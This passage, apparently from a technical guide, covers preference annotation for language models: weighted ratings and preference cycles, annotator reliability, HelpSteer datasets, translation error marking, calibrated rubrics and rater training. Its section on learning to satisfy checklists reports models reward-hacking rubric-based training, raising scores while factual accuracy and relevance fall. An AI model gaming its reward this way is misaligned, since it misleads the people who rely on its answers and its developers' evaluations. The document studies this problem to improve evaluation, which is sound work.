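| B | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6.4 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 9 | 7.0 |

The totals put the outputs in the order C, A, B. In pairwise comparisons, the annotator preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so the totals match two of these preferences and reverse the one for B over C.

To see why totals can't cycle, write aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ for the ratings on attribute i, and wᵢ for its weight. A's margin over B is

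w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

A's margin over B, B's margin over C and C's margin over A add up to zero, because every rating appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, always multiplied by the same weight. In a cycle all three margins would be positive, which is impossible if they add up to zero. In the example the margins are 0.5, −0.6 and 0.1.

This is only arithmetic, and it would work just as well if the annotator had rolled dice for the ratings. It also works for any weights, although different weights can put a different answer first:

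| Accuracy, completeness, clarity | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 6.9 | 6.4 | 7.0 | C, A, B |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 | A, C, B |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 6.3 | 7.2 | 6.2 | B, A, C |

None of these orders contains a contradiction, so a project can't find the right weights by looking for cycles. A small change in a rating can also change the order. If the annotator had given C an 8 for clarity instead of a 9, A would have come first with the original weights.

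Adding up the weighted ratings also assumes that clarity is worth the same however accurate the answer is. With the original weights, an answer rated 1 for accuracy, 9 for completeness and 10 for clarity gets 5.2, while one rated 8, 3 and 1 gets 5.1. The first answer is wrong, and its clarity may only make readers more likely to believe it. The project could cap each total at the accuracy rating, which would lower the first answer to 1 and leave the second at 5.1. The preferences still couldn't cycle, because any fixed formula that uses only an answer's own ratings gives that answer a single score.

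### How cycles can return

The proof fails if a response's ratings change from one comparison to the next. Suppose the annotator rates the responses again for each pair and overlooks B's weak citations when comparing it with C. If B gets 8 for accuracy in that comparison instead of 5, its total rises to 7.9, above C's 7.0. A still beats B and C still beats A, so the original cycle returns, even though the weights are fixed and the totals are correct.

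Cycles also return if the project ignores the size of the differences and prefers whichever response wins on more attributes, as in the counting rule described earlier. In the first table, B beats A on completeness and clarity, C beats B on accuracy and clarity, and A beats C on accuracy and completeness, so counting wins produces a cycle even though adding up the same ratings gives an order.

Public benchmark results contain many cycles of this kind. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, used records of 23 older language models on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The records include each model's speed and the length of its output as well as its accuracy. In formal logic, the three measures rank three of the models like this:

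| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

If each measure gets one vote, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. That number is high partly because they tried up to about 35,000 combinations per subject, pairing every set of three measures from a list of six with every set of three models that had complete data.

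Individual triads cycled much less often. In tests on preselected sets of three models and three measures, the vote was transitive 98.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for random rankings. But many of those sets included several nearly identical measures of accuracy, which rarely rank models differently. When the measures were accuracy, speed and length, and the sets contained three or more models, voting gave a complete ranking in only 81% of cases. An annotation project that counts wins can therefore expect more cycles when its attributes rank the outputs differently.

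If a project replaces ratings with ranks before adding them up, the totals can't cycle within one set of responses, but a new response can change the other responses' ranks and reverse the order of two of them. When Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average rank and then added a sixteenth, they found reversals among the original 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects. If a project works out the ranks separately for each pair, adding them up is the same as counting wins.

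### Reliability of split judgments

A transitive total is of little use if another annotator would give very different ratings. Reliability was also a concern when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) considered having reviewers score grant proposals by criterion. According to the US health department (HHS), reviewers liked the idea but wanted someone to test whether it improved reliability and how much time it added. NIH refused to switch, on the grounds that nobody had compared scoring by criterion with the existing method on scientific material.

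In *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) had some participants at scientific conventions give each talk one overall rating and others rate it on five criteria. Raters who used the criteria agreed with each other more in four of six sessions, and the difference was significant in three. In a second experiment, with posters, the criterion ratings were again more reliable, but the difference wasn't significant. NIH introduced criterion scores in May 2009 (NIH, 2011).

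Some of the improvement could come from averaging. Random errors partly cancel in the sum of five ratings, so the sum can be more reliable than a single rating even if people judge each criterion no better than they judge the whole.

Ratings of individual attributes can be much less reliable than an overall rating. AAC&U's *VALUE Research Hub* describes a study of student speeches in which agreement between expert and nonexpert raters was 0.63 for the overall score, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement was 0.65 for visual aids, but only 0.41 for persuasiveness and 0.23 for word choice. If a project gives a large weight to an attribute like word choice, its total may be less reliable than a single overall rating.

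A later set of experiments is closer to pairwise labeling because the participants also compared the options in pairs. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010), people evaluated colleges described by four characteristics. With 10 colleges, the order derived from their separate ratings of each characteristic matched their pairwise choices better than their overall ratings did, but this advantage disappeared with 60 colleges. The participants were shown the characteristics, but annotators have to infer accuracy and completeness from pages of prose.

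Participants in all three experiments preferred giving overall ratings. One possible reason, which Arkes and colleagues tested with job applicants, is that an overall rating makes it easier to include things that shouldn't count. Separate ratings did generally distinguish more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics. But an overall rating also lets annotators respond to a real strength or flaw that is missing from the project's list of attributes. If none of the attributes covers whether an answer suits a town of 8,000 people, an annotator who notices that C's advice only works for a city has nowhere to record it.

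### The HelpSteer datasets

For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), contractors rated 37,120 responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness is an overall judgment, so the annotators gave each response one holistic rating and four narrower ones.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected another 21,362 rated responses and reported how well annotators agreed, using a weighted kappa. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large differences more than small ones.

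| Attribute | First collection | After clearer guidance and checks | After removing disputed samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The later agreement figures are partly a result of filtering, because the team recruited up to five annotators per response and kept the three who agreed most. By the end it had excluded about half of all the annotations. Agreement on coherence may look worse than it is, because nearly every response was coherent (the average was 3.6 out of 4) and kappa tends to be low when almost everything deserves the same rating.

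Ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest that once responses are all coherent, factual accuracy largely decides whether they help. The correlation could also come from a *halo effect*, in which an annotator who likes a response may rate it highly on everything, including attributes they haven't checked. A halo effect doesn't cause cycles, since each response still has one set of ratings, but the project pays for several ratings and gets roughly one overall impression. Having different people rate different attributes would help separate the two explanations, because one person's opinion of a response couldn't then affect both ratings.

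For a single score, HelpSteer2 used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. These weights were chosen because they best separated good from bad responses on the original RewardBench, so they reflect that benchmark's priorities as much as any user's. Coherence affects the score even less than its weight suggests. A difference of one standard deviation in the human ratings changes the score by about 1.0 point for correctness, 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for coherence. Correctness and helpfulness nearly always rise and fall together, so the score comes close to counting the same quality twice.

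HelpSteer2 needed about 1,000 annotators, five times as many as its predecessor, and at least two people reviewed every annotation. The team also cut the number of responses per prompt from four to two to reduce the annotators' mental load. With more responses, rating can take less reading time than comparing pairs. An annotator can rate six long reports after reading each one once, but comparing all 15 pairs takes up to 30 readings, fewer if the annotator remembers some of the reports.

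HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released in 2025, doesn't include attribute ratings. Wang and colleagues asked annotators for one preference on the six-step scale and a reason of 10 to 50 words. A companion dataset contains longer written comments on each response. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) turned these comments into something like attribute ratings by using a language model to extract yes-or-no judgments, such as whether the information is accurate or whether the code is readable. They kept a judgment only if all the other annotators had mentioned a similar quality, which reduced 1.2 million judgments to about 100,000.

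Those that remained covered 1,414 differently worded qualities. Clarity, accuracy and relevance were the most common, followed by many rarer ones. Many of the labels overlap, but a fixed list of five attributes still seems unlikely to cover everything annotators care about. Reward models trained on the yes-or-no judgments could outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on matching data. Cycles can't arise when a model scores every response on the same question, but they can when a developer changes the question from pair to pair, as happened with the UltraFeedback ratings in the first section.

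### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have used several of these methods. Judges at WMT, the field's annual evaluation campaign, once ranked several translations of each sentence. In 2017 WMT switched to scoring each translation from 0 to 100, and more recently it has asked annotators to mark the errors as well.

*Beyond Prompts* (2026) summarizes the main versions. Under MQM, annotators highlight each error and record its type and severity, and a formula converts these records into a score. Under ESA, they highlight errors, mark the severity of each, and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. A newer method, RATE, has five severity levels, separate scores for accuracy and fluency, and an overall score calculated from the severities. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators used MQM for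 two language pairs and ESA for the rest.

All three methods score each translation separately, so the scores can't cycle. An ESA score is still a holistic judgment, although the annotator gives it after looking for specific faults. The MQM and RATE scores come from fixed formulas, so a preference can be traced to particular errors.

But annotators often find different errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that RATE annotators marked 65% of the errors that a group using ESA had marked. The ESA group marked 52% of the errors that RATE annotators had marked, and WMT's own ESA annotations included only 21% of them. Some of the extra marks may be matters of taste, but people don't agree well even on which passages are free of errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.47 on that question between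 two rounds of human annotation, where 1 would be perfect. Scores based on marked errors can therefore be transitive and still depend on which errors the annotator noticed.

In 2026 WMT brought back side-by-side comparison, but not rankings. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) introduces the new method, in which annotators see several translations of a document at once and mark and score each one. This is faster, and it lets annotators see what one translation gets right that another misses. However, there are too many systems to show all their translations together. If a translation's score changes when it appears beside different translations, preferences taken from the separate screens could form a cycle, as in the example where B's accuracy rating changed. Averaging each translation's scores and then comparing the averages prevents this.

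The 2026 release contains 102,060 annotated items from 48 systems, and *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in it, or five to six per item. Language models may take over some of this annotation. The best evaluator in *Beyond Prompts* detects errors about as well as experts at roughly a twentieth of the cost.

Marking errors would work better for judging the accuracy of long answers than their completeness. An annotator checking a translation can see from the source text what it should contain, but one judging advice on heat pumps has to know, or work out, what a full answer would cover.

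### When ratings and choices disagree

An annotator may rate C above B and still choose B over C. One reason is that some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. Anyone who reads C can tell it is clear, but an annotator new to the subject may not realize that C leaves out planning law until they see that B includes it.

The psychologist Christopher Hsee calls this property *evaluability*. In one experiment, he asked people to value used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and an intact cover, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary valued the intact one more highly, because a torn cover is obviously bad and few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People who saw both preferred the one with more entries.

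An attribute that is hard to judge from one answer alone loses influence on the ranking, even if it has a large weight. With weights of 30% for accuracy, 50% for completeness and 20% for clarity, B came first with 7.2 and C last with 6.2. Suppose the annotator instead sees each answer alone, isn't sure what it should cover, and rates completeness 6 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. B's total falls to 6.2 and C's rises to 7.2. Completeness still has the largest weight, but its ratings now hardly differ, so accuracy and clarity determine the order.

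Choosing can also distort the weights. In 1988, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described a *prominence effect*, in which people tend to choose the option that is better on the most important attribute, even when their other judgments imply that the second option makes up for it on other attributes. With the original weights, C beats A by 0.1, but an annotator who has to pick one might well take A because choosing the more accurate output is easy to defend.

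It isn't obvious which answer to trust when the two methods conflict. The town's officials will probably read only one response, so separate ratings are closer to their experience. But if that response leaves out planning law, the omission will hurt them whether or not they notice it, so an annotator who has seen a fuller answer is probably the better judge of completeness. The case for separate ratings is stronger where the conflict comes from the prominence effect, provided the weights describe what the officials need.

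*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) also measures how often the two methods disagree on model responses. In the study, 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, with two students judging each pair. Each student rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same responses in pairs or stated no preference.

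Agreement between students was similar for both methods, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices. But when Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each student's ratings with the same student's choices, they matched only 60% of the time, hardly better than the 59% agreement between two different students who were both choosing. Most of the mismatches were mild, with one method showing a preference and the other showing none (28% of cases). In the remaining 12%, the preference was reversed.

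Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the two tasks measure different things. Their data can't establish this, because no student did the same task twice. Some students might have changed their minds just as often if they had repeated the ratings. The instructions also left "quality" undefined on purpose, so a student could have emphasized safety on one occasion and helpfulness on the other.

The HelpSteer2 annotators were much more consistent. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness. The equivalent figure for Dsouza and Kovatchev's students was 0.55. Much of the gap is probably due to the procedure, since the HelpSteer2 annotators wrote down ratings for both responses just before choosing between them, and the published figures are averages over the annotators who agreed most.

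Even so, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A forced choice can record differences that are too small to show up on a five-point scale. Some of those preferences will reflect real differences and others will be guesses, so turning equal ratings into ties loses some information but avoids some accidental cycles.

Language models show the same kind of mismatch. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that every model tested often contradicted its own scores when comparing responses in pairs, especially on the harder questions. The paper also reports high rates of inconsistency among human annotators, including failures of transitivity. These rates include verdicts that were merely unstable, so they don't show how often a person would repeat the same cycle.

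Reward models have performed about equally well so far whether trained on ratings or on choices. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained models on ratings and on choices for the same responses and tested them on RewardBench. The best model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best one trained only on choices scored 92.7. Training on ratings of all five attributes gave 92.4, no improvement over helpfulness alone. A model trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on choices reached 93.7, which suggests that each format provides information the other lacks. However, with only two responses per prompt, the data contained no triads, so the experiment couldn't test whether ratings help when an annotator's choices form a cycle.

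## Calibrated rubrics

In the previous section, the cycle among the heat-pump answers came back when B's accuracy rating changed from one comparison to the next. A *calibrated rubric* is a set of written criteria with defined score levels and example responses. A project calibrates it by training raters to apply it consistently and checking that they do. Calibration gives each score a fixed meaning, which a list of attributes alone does not, so that a 4 for accuracy means the same thing across responses, sessions and raters.

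### Building one rubric item

Two answers in an earlier example give cost estimates without sources. B, the most complete answer, gets the network's cost badly wrong, and C, which is short and clear, gets it right. A vague rubric item might read: "Rate the accuracy of the claims from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent)."

One annotator gives B a 4 because nine of its ten main claims are right, and C a 3 because it cites no source for the cost. Another gives B a 2 because the one wrong claim is the figure the town most needs, and C a 5 because everything in it is true. Both follow the instruction but rank the answers in opposite orders. One person could also produce both rankings on different days.

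A better item specifies what to check and how much each fault matters. The rater checks up to ten of the claims that matter most to the user's decision, always including any cost estimate, whether or not they have sources. An error is major if it could change the decision of someone who relied on the claim, and minor otherwise. A missing source for an important figure is also a minor error.

| Score | Accuracy of claims | Example |
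|---|---|---|
| 5 | No errors | All figures are right and match their sources |
| 4 | One or two minor errors, none major | The cost is right but has no source |
| 3 | Three or more minor errors, none major | The cost is right, but three dates are wrong |
| 2 | One major error | The cost is half the true figure |
| 1 | Two or more major errors | The cost is half the true figure, and the answer wrongly says no planning permission is needed |

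B now gets a 2 and C a 4, and both annotators should reach these scores if they check the cost. The table only summarizes the example answers. Raters would need the complete answers, with notes explaining each score, because they could still disagree about what counts as a major error. Jeong (2015) points out that raters interpret vague rubric language differently. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* tested written descriptions of score levels with handlers of search dogs and found that the descriptions alone weren't enough for some raters.

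The new item also involves a value judgment, because an answer with one major error now scores below an answer with any number of minor ones. That seems right for a town about to spend a lot of money, but it might not suit a project with other users.

### The calibration cycle

Exam boards have long experience of keeping scores consistent across many raters. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) sets out how the US testing organization ETS does this for essays and spoken answers. A labeling project could follow much the same steps:

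1. **Pilot.** A few people score a varied sample with the draft rubric and discuss their disagreements. If they can't agree on whether a missing source is a minor error, the wording needs work.
2. **Choose examples.** Several experts agree on a score for each example. The examples should cover all levels and show different ways of reaching the same level, so that raters don't take one style of writing for the standard. They should also include odd cases.
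3. **Train the raters.** Raters study the rubric and practice on examples.
4. **Test them.** Each rater scores responses for which the experts have already agreed on scores. ETS commonly allows a second attempt, and some programs repeat the test before every scoring session.
5. **Watch for errors.** The project mixes pre-scored responses into the ordinary work. In ETS's two case studies, every 20th response was pre-scored in one program and every 10th in the other. Senior raters also rescore some of each rater's work.
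6. **Check for drift.** *Rater drift* is a gradual change in the standard that raters apply. One ETS program mixes 2,000 responses from earlier years into the current work and compares the new scores with the old ones. If responses that originally got a 2 now average more than 2.25 or less than 1.75, staff investigate.
7. **Revise.** The same program reviews any pre-scored response on which fewer than 60% of raters match the agreed score. Sometimes the agreed score is wrong, and sometimes the response falls between two levels and works better as a training example.

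The drift check compares averages, so it can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose raters rescore 40 answers that originally got a 4. If 12 of them now get a 3, the average falls to 3.7 and staff will notice. But if another 12 get a 5, the average is still 4, although 60% of the scores have changed. Staff who are worried about changing criteria should also count how many individual scores have changed.

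### What training and examples achieve

The best-studied way to train raters is *frame-of-reference training*, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981 for people who assess employees. The trainer explains each dimension and what different levels of performance look like. Trainees rate an example, compare their scores with those of experts, and discuss the differences. For the accuracy item, the trainer would explain to trainees who gave B a 4 why one wrong cost estimate outweighs nine correct claims.

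*Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports the results of two meta-analyses. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations in the 1994 analysis and by 0.50 in the 2012 update, *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues). If accuracy follows a bell curve, a 0.50 improvement makes the average trained rater more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters. The lower figure is probably the better guide because the update covers more than four times as many studies.

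Roch and colleagues found that training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which is how strongly a rater's scores on each dimension correlate with the experts' scores. This is encouraging for calculating preferences from ratings, because preferences depend more on the order of the scores than on their level. However, all of these studies define accuracy as closeness to the experts' scores, so training will also pass on any mistake the experts share.

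*Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (2016) tested raters right after training and again after two weeks without practice, and found that trained raters agreed more closely with the experts than a control group did.

Results from medical exams are weaker. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies and found inconsistent effects, with the clearest benefits for borderline performances. In one 1980 study in the review, examiners scored videos, received up to two and a half hours of training, and scored the same videos again two months later. Training didn't significantly improve their agreement, but the study had only 18 examiners in three groups, so it could have detected only a large effect.

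Training may also do little for errors that raters fail to notice. In their own experiment, Rosales Sánchez and colleagues showed 85 students a short film and asked which of 155 events had occurred in it. The students improved each time they repeated the test, but the type of training made no difference, even though one program taught observation. A trained annotator may therefore know that a wrong cost estimate is a major error and still not find it. The instruction to check every cost estimate addresses that problem more directly.

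Examples on the rating scale also seem to help. In a 2002 meta-analysis of job interviews, Taylor and Small compared studies that used *anchored rating scales*, where descriptions or examples mark the levels, with studies that didn't. Reliability between interviewers was 0.77 with anchors and 0.73 without, and the correlation between interview scores and job performance was 0.35 with anchors and 0.26 without. The interviews may have differed in other ways, so the anchors don't necessarily explain the whole difference.

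*Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?* (Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh, 2023) reports an experiment in which 36 untrained students rated children's letters in one of three ways. Some gave each letter an overall mark from 1 to 10, some filled in a checklist of 15 yes-or-no items, and some placed each letter on a scale marked by five example letters. Differences in strictness between raters accounted for 35% of the variation in overall marks, but only 8% with either the checklist or the example letters.

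Despite this large improvement, the reliability of a single rater did not differ significantly between the methods, ranging from 0.48 to 0.64 out of a perfect 1. Reliability here depends on whether raters agree about which letters are better, and a strict rater can put letters in the same order as a lenient one. Examples and checklists made raters more alike in how strictly they marked overall, but reduced their disagreements over particular letters much less. Those disagreements matter more for preferences because they change the order of the letters. With any of the methods, Bouwer and colleagues needed at least two raters to reach a reliability of 0.70 on both writing tasks.

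They also tested whether the example letters worked for other writing tasks. When the topic changed but the genre stayed the same, the combined reliability of five raters remained at 0.90 or higher. For letters of advice instead of persuasion, it fell to 0.87 with one set of examples and 0.84 with the other, but only the fall to 0.84 was statistically significant. A labeling project may therefore be able to use one set of examples for many prompts that ask for similar kinds of answer.

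### Correcting for a severe rater

Some raters remain stricter than others after training. The *many-facet Rasch model*, an extension of a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates how strict each rater is and allows for it. In the form that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to ratings of summaries, the chance of a score of c + 1 compared with a score of c follows from

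log [P(c + 1)/P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the response, ρ is the severity of the rater, and δ is the difficulty of getting a high score on the criterion. The threshold τ_c measures how hard it is to move from score c to the next higher score. All four are in log-odds, so they can be added and subtracted.

Suppose two raters, Omar and Lena, score accuracy from 1 to 5. The criterion's difficulty is 0, and the four thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Omar's severity is 0 and Lena's is 2. For a response of quality 2, Omar's log-odds of giving a 4 instead of a 3 are 2 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 1, and his log-odds of giving a 5 instead of a 4 are −1, so his most likely score is 4. Lena's log-odds of giving a 4 instead of a 3 are 2 − 2 − 0 − 1 = −1, and her most likely score is 3.

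Now suppose Lena and Omar each give a 3 to a different answer. A 3 from Omar suggests a quality of 0, but a 3 from Lena suggests a quality of 2, which Omar would score about 4 on average. After the correction, the answer Lena scored is ahead by about one level.

To estimate severity, the project needs some answers that both Lena and Omar have scored, or a chain of other raters linking the two. Without either, low scores from Lena could mean that she is strict or that she happened to get worse answers.

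The correction helps when different people rate different responses to the same prompt. It does not remove cycles in one person's judgments, because it raises all of Lena's scores without changing how she orders the responses.

The model also can't correct the scores of a rater who changes criteria from item to item. Suppose Lena judges one answer's accuracy by its errors, the next by its number of sources and another by how confident it sounds. If her average over many answers is the same as Omar's, the model will estimate that she is as strict as he is and correct nothing. Her scores will often be far from the model's predictions, which may reveal the problem, but someone has to find the cause and have the answers rescored.

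The formula also has only one θ for each response. If the same rater gives one response 5 for accuracy and 1 for clarity, and another response 3 for both, the model assigns them equal quality because their totals are equal. It treats the contrast between accuracy and clarity as noise. A team that cares about such trade-offs should fit the model to each attribute separately and then apply its own weights.

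Language models used as raters have some of the same problems. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted many-facet Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech and found that they differed systematically from human raters in severity. They also differed in how they used the rating scale, how much the order of the questions affected them, and how they responded to the group a text targeted. A single severity correction for each model can't remove the other differences.

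### Which cycles a rubric prevents

Under the threshold rule described earlier, the annotator ignored any accuracy gap below 2. This produced a cycle among responses A, B and C, which had accuracy ratings of 9, 8 and 7 and clarity ratings of 3, 5 and 7. Defined levels replace the threshold with fixed boundaries. If ratings of 8 and above form the top level and 7 belongs to the next one, A and B count as equally accurate, and B wins on clarity. Both beat C on accuracy, so the order is B, A, C. The annotator can still put accuracy first and use clarity to decide between responses at the same accuracy level. The cycle disappears because two responses at the same level as a third are always at the same level as each other.

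The boundary is somewhat arbitrary. B is only 1 point more accurate than C, and the same gap doesn't count between A and B. If the top level began at 9, the order would be A, C, B.

Levels also create ties. Two responses with random scores on a single five-level item tie 20% of the time. Adding three such items with equal weights reduces this to 11%, and weights of 50%, 30% and 20% reduce it to 3%. Real responses to the same prompt often have similar scores, so ties will be more common than these figures. If a project makes annotators choose between tied responses in pairs, cycles can return among those responses.

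Checking every cost estimate removes one standard that depended on the pair, but other influences are harder to control. *Integrating behavioral assessment in instructional design for competency-based medical education* warns of contrast effects, in which raters judge a performance against the one they saw just before it. An average answer may get a 4 after a terrible one and a 3 after an excellent one. If each answer gets a single rating, contrast effects can't cause a cycle, but they can put the answers in the wrong order. Showing answers in random order spreads the effect across them, and example responses give raters a more stable comparison.

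Shifting criteria can also be only partly corrected. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations for supervisors who observe medical trainees, reports that recent experiences and first impressions commonly influence the criteria supervisors apply, and that training reduces these effects without eliminating them. Definitions limit how much an annotator's idea of accuracy can shift, but the weights they give different attributes can still change if they make the final choice as a whole, which is a reason to calculate the total instead.

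Annotators also still make random slips, and ratings make them harder to see. When an annotator compares three answers in pairs, a slip sometimes produces a cycle, which shows the project that a verdict may be wrong. Ranking the answers by their total ratings never produces a cycle, so the ranking looks normal even if it contains a slip. The absence of cycles is therefore not evidence that a rubric works well, and the project needs a second set of ratings to check.

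Annotators could also keep comparing outputs in pairs and use the rubric only as guidance. That should make cycles rarer, but the training studies don't show by how much, because they measured accuracy and agreement, not cycles.

### Rubrics for language models

Since 2025, developers have widely used rubrics to test and train language models. Most of these rubrics are checklists of yes-or-no questions written for a single prompt. This format avoids having to define what a score of 4 means, but someone still has to decide what counts as a yes.

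OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations, each with criteria written by physicians. Each criterion has a positive or negative point value, so a response can gain points for including something useful and lose points for doing something harmful (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used similar checklists for training. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer, and labeled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. These labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A response earns the points for a Pitfall criterion by avoiding what it describes. GPT-4o-mini judged which criteria each response met, and the reward was the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria.

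Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, so their strongest method is a holistic judgment by a judge who has read the criteria. They compared several ways of training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HealthBench prompts:

| Basis for the training score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall impression | 23.9% |
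| Overall comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A judge given a reference answer but no rubric achieves most of the gain that rubrics show over an overall impression. The rubric itself adds about 4 points. Physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer, so using a model could reduce costs. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

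Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with holistic scores from a language model, not with human preference labels, so their experiment doesn't show whether a rubric is better than asking people which of two responses they prefer. They also tested how well judge models could tell a practitioner-approved answer from a deliberately altered version. The rubric improved accuracy for judges of every size, especially small ones, but spotting an altered answer is easier than choosing between two good answers with different strengths.

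Language models' grades on single criteria agree reasonably well with experts' grades. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for both missed and wrongly credited criteria, which is within the range of agreement between human experts.

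The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes later work that extended the method by combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions with definite answers. It reports that the combination did better than either alone.

### Learning to satisfy the checklist

A language model in training produces huge numbers of responses and learns whatever raises its score, so it can exploit weaknesses in a rubric that would matter little with human writers. Some of these weaknesses lie in how the judge applies the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as Gunjal and colleagues had done, and examined the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at the start of training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B,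 a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

The most common mistake was accepting a response that met only part of a criterion, such as one that named a treatment when the criterion asked for both the treatment and its dose. Human raters could easily make the same mistake, so rubric writers should split such criteria into separate items.

A better judge doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. Suppose a checklist for the heat-pump question has four criteria: a correct cost estimate (Essential), planning law (Important), very cold winters (Important) and a timetable (Optional). B gets the cost wrong but covers the rest, and scores 1.7 out of 2.7, or 63%. C gets only the cost right and scores 37%. B scores higher because it covers more criteria, even though its cost estimate would mislead the town.

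Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90% of the weight in their rubrics went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to correctness or things it should avoid. In HealthBench the split was 76% to 23%. Useful content is easy to list, but nobody can list every way an answer might be wrong, padded or irrelevant. Jeong cites a similar warning from education, that students may assume anything missing from the rubric doesn't matter.

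Mahmoud and colleagues used the better judge to train a model on medical questions. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. Its HealthBench score rose throughout training, so a higher score on a rubric-based test like the one Gunjal and colleagues used doesn't guarantee a better answer.

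*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical consultations. Training on a rubric raised coverage by 5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28. Of two judges that saw no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in nearly all. All of these judges are language models, and they might penalize long answers more than people would. But the loss of factual correctness would be a problem for any reader.

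*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to find and repair defects in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. Each step applies the same criteria to all responses to a prompt, so their scores still form an order.

For human labeling, a simpler precaution is to have some annotators compare a sample of responses without the rubric. If they regularly prefer the response with the lower rubric total, the rubric probably leaves out something that matters to them, and the reasons they give can help identify which criterion to add.

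## Ranking several responses, allowing ties and checking for cycles

Direct comparison can reveal strengths and flaws that a rubric leaves out. Projects that keep using it can have annotators rank several responses at once, let them declare ties, or continue collecting pairwise judgments and check them for cycles.

### Ranking several responses at once

When an annotator ranks K responses from best to worst, each response is preferred to every response below it, so one ranking yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise labels. That makes 3 labels for three responses, 10 for five and 36 for nine. These labels can't form a cycle because they all come from the same order.

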